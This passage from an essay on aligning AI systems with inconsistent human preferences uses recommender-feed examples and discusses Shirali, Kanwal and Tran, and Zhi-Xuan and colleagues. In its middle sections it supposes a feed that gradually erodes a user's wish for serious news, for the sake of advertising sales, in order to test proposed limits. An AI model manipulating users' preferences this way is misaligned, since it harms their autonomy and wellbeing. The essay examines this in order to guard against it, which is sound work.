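Compass changed what the feed contained, so if it worked at all, the share of wanted videos was bound to rise. The viewing times are more informative. In both groups, people spent roughly as much of their time on wanted videos as the feed's contents would predict, or slightly more. They seem to have mostly watched what the feed showed them, like Joe at the cafeteria counter. A tool can therefore help someone act on a higher-order preference without first changing her tastes. But Compass also prompted some of the preferences it then satisfied, and a study of fifteen people over ten days is too small and short to show whether those preferences last.

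### Teaching an algorithm by refusing

Martin could also try to train the feed himself by refusing sensational articles. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this would be worth the effort. In the paper's mathematical model, a rational "system 2" decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive "system 1" decides how long to stay. The algorithm optimizes for long visits. Sensational articles hold everyone's attention for longer, but they are more rewarding only for users like Ruth.

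Suppose a serious article is worth 5 points to Martin and a sensational one 4. Enough other users are like Ruth that the feed shows sensational articles by default. If he opens them all, he gets 4 points each time. If he refuses one, he gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns what kind of user he is and gives him 5 points each time from then on. Let γ be the value to him now of a point from the next article. Refusing is worthwhile if:

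5γ/(1 − γ) > 4/(1 − γ)

This requires γ above 0.8. Shirali expresses the result as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which in this example must be longer than five articles. If a serious article is worth only 4.5 points, the horizon must be longer than nine. A user with a shorter horizon opens everything, and the feed shapes his behavior.

A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier. If Martin loses half a point by pressing it, and he spends twice as long on sensational articles as on serious ones, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. He can now open some sensational articles and use the button to signal what he really wants.

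Shirali's result means that Martin could make his 80 sensational choices and still strongly wish to read something else. If he does not look far enough ahead, he will behave exactly like Ruth. But the model assumes that he has a fully rational part that knows what each article is worth to him, much like the inner rational agent that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise.

### Judging by the preferences a person ends with

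All these methods try to find out what someone wants, although using them may change it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should treat people's preferences as part of what an AI system affects, and limit how it may affect them. One of their limits, which they call reflective endorsement, is:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens between the person and the system, θ_T is her preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by those final preferences. The system must keep D below a small number, ε. This constraint has some appeal, because people are often grateful later for efforts they disliked at the time, and often regret things they enjoyed.

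The trouble is that the system helps to produce θ_T. Consider three feeds that Martin might use for a year:

| What the feed does | Martin at the end | Satisfied with the year? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually adds serious articles he can enjoy | Prefers serious articles | Yes |
| Shows more and more gossip until he stops caring about serious news | Content with gossip | Yes |
| Leaves his choices as they are | Still torn | No |

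The feed that wore down Martin's wish passes the test, while the feed that left him alone fails it. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits, inner coherence, restricts how much a person's layers of preference may conflict. It doesn't help here, because Martin achieves rational integration with either of the first two feeds, just as Stanovich's smoker John could by giving up either preference.

Kanwal and Tran anticipate manipulation and also limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. Suppose we could put Martin on a scale from 0, where he is content with gossip, to 12, where he is devoted to serious news. He starts at 6 and would stay there under the baseline. The helpful feed moves him up by half a point a month and the harmful one moves him down by half a point a month. After a year, each has departed from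 the baseline by a total of:

0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 39

Any limit that rules out the harmful feed also rules out the helpful one, but this result changes with a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a good tutor would have moved Martin up by a quarter of a point a month, the helpful feed's total is 19.5 and the harmful feed's is 58.5. But choosing the tutor as the baseline means having already decided in which direction Martin should change.

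Another limit is that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would rule out a feed that lied to Martin about serious news, but not one that gave him a lot of gossip. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits do not determine which changes are improvements, and that someone has to decide which are.

They also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule. Since Martin might end up preferring either kind of article, the system could rarely do anything else.

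Developers could instead ask Martin at the start which changes he would welcome, and tell him at the end how the feed had changed him. If he learned that the feed had removed his wish for the sake of advertising sales, he might no longer be satisfied. Requiring his approval at both times would rule out the harmful feed, but also some changes that people value, such as coming to love a kind of music they once despised.

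### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as roughly maximising a reward and builds AI systems to maximise it for them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and traces the use of preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference.

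They argue that, as a description of people, the approach leaves out choices that nobody can settle by weighing the options. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 for moving would decide the matter, but it doesn't. A reward function has to rate one option higher or both the same, so it cannot represent her position.

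They also think preferences are built from reasons, and propose modelling a choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Martin might judge articles by how amusing and how informative they are, and give more weight to information on the morning of an election. A system that modelled these standards and their weights could predict what he would want in new situations better than one that recorded only that he picks gossip 80% of the time.

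To learn from people's errors, they recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This gives more weight to choices people have thought about longer. It would favour Martin's considered request for serious news over a hasty click, but it is a risky general rule. The students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it a few weeks later than those who did not.

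As a norm, expected utility theory requires a person to rank every pair of options, and its defenders use a money pump to argue for this. Suppose the woman holds a permit to stay, and has no preference between staying and moving. A dealer swaps her permit for a visa to move, then swaps the visa for a permit to stay with £100 less. She had no preference against either swap, but she ends up worse off than she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley and others, reply that a person can avoid such exploitation without a complete ranking by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, the woman can refuse the second swap because it would leave her with £100 less than if she had kept her original permit.

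They add that the axioms permit cruel preferences as well as kind ones. They conclude that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should not assume it knows what someone wants. It should help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, respect the values behind a request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

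A good librarian meets most of these standards. She gives Ruth the gossip magazine without comment. If Martin has asked for help reading more widely, she gives him the magazine too and mentions a serious article he might enjoy. She still needs to know about his wish, so changing the target does not remove the need for evidence of higher-order preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than how much they would personally like to receive it. This makes the approach more practical than it may sound, but the judgements are no more reliable, because annotators can contradict themselves about what is helpful just as they can about what they like.

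### What a defender can say

The best defence of preference-based methods is that a sufficiently careful version would produce much the same assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede parts of this. They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. They also accept that a system could aim at the preferences people would have with more information, and that uncertainty about what to maximise might make a maximiser safer.

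Uncertainty can also make a maximiser ask questions. Suppose a system thinks there is a 60% chance that Martin would be better off with serious articles. The right choice of articles is worth 2 points to him and the wrong choice −2. Asking him first is worth 1.5 points, because it leads to the right choice but takes some effort. The expected values are:

show serious articles: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

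show sensational articles: 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4

ask him: 1.5

The system asks, as a good assistant would, without needing a written standard that tells it to. But it would stop asking once it was more than 87.5% sure, so this behavior depends on the system not being overconfident.

A defender can also argue that the standards might themselves come from people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories and still think it wrong to build one. But developers could ask people which chatbot they would prefer to exist, all things considered. That preference would include their moral views and might lead to the same standard. If people disagree about the standard, someone must still decide how much each person's view counts.

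The reply is convincing about asking and deferring, and about narrow tasks, but weaker when people's values change for reasons other than learning something. Suppose Martin could become either a contented reader of gossip or a contented reader of serious news, both with full information. The system cannot determine from his informed preferences which to encourage. A standard for assistants can resolve this by requiring the system to encourage neither without his consent. A defender could write that rule into the reward function, but the rule would not come from Martin's preferences about articles.

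### Whether people need to want to be rational

These approaches make very different assumptions about a drive toward rationality:

| Approach | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Axioms fixed in advance | Consistency serves everyone's interests, so individuals need not be asked whether they want it |
| Armstrong's verdicts | Some people care about being rational more than others, and their verdicts should count accordingly |
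| Reflective dialogue and Compass | People will reflect if prompted, and what they say then is a better guide than their habits |
| Shirali's model | Part of each person is already rational and knows what it wants |
| Constructive alignment | Agreement between levels of preference is good for people, whether or not they seek it |
| Standards for assistants | People act for reasons, which need not make their preferences complete or consistent |

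Only Armstrong's proposal weights a person's rational judgments by how strongly she wants to be rational. This matters for Ruth, who has never asked to examine her tastes. If a chatbot persuaded her in ten minutes that she ought to read serious news, a developer who trusted reflection would change her feed. Under Armstrong's proposal, the developer would first have to find out how much she wants to be rational.
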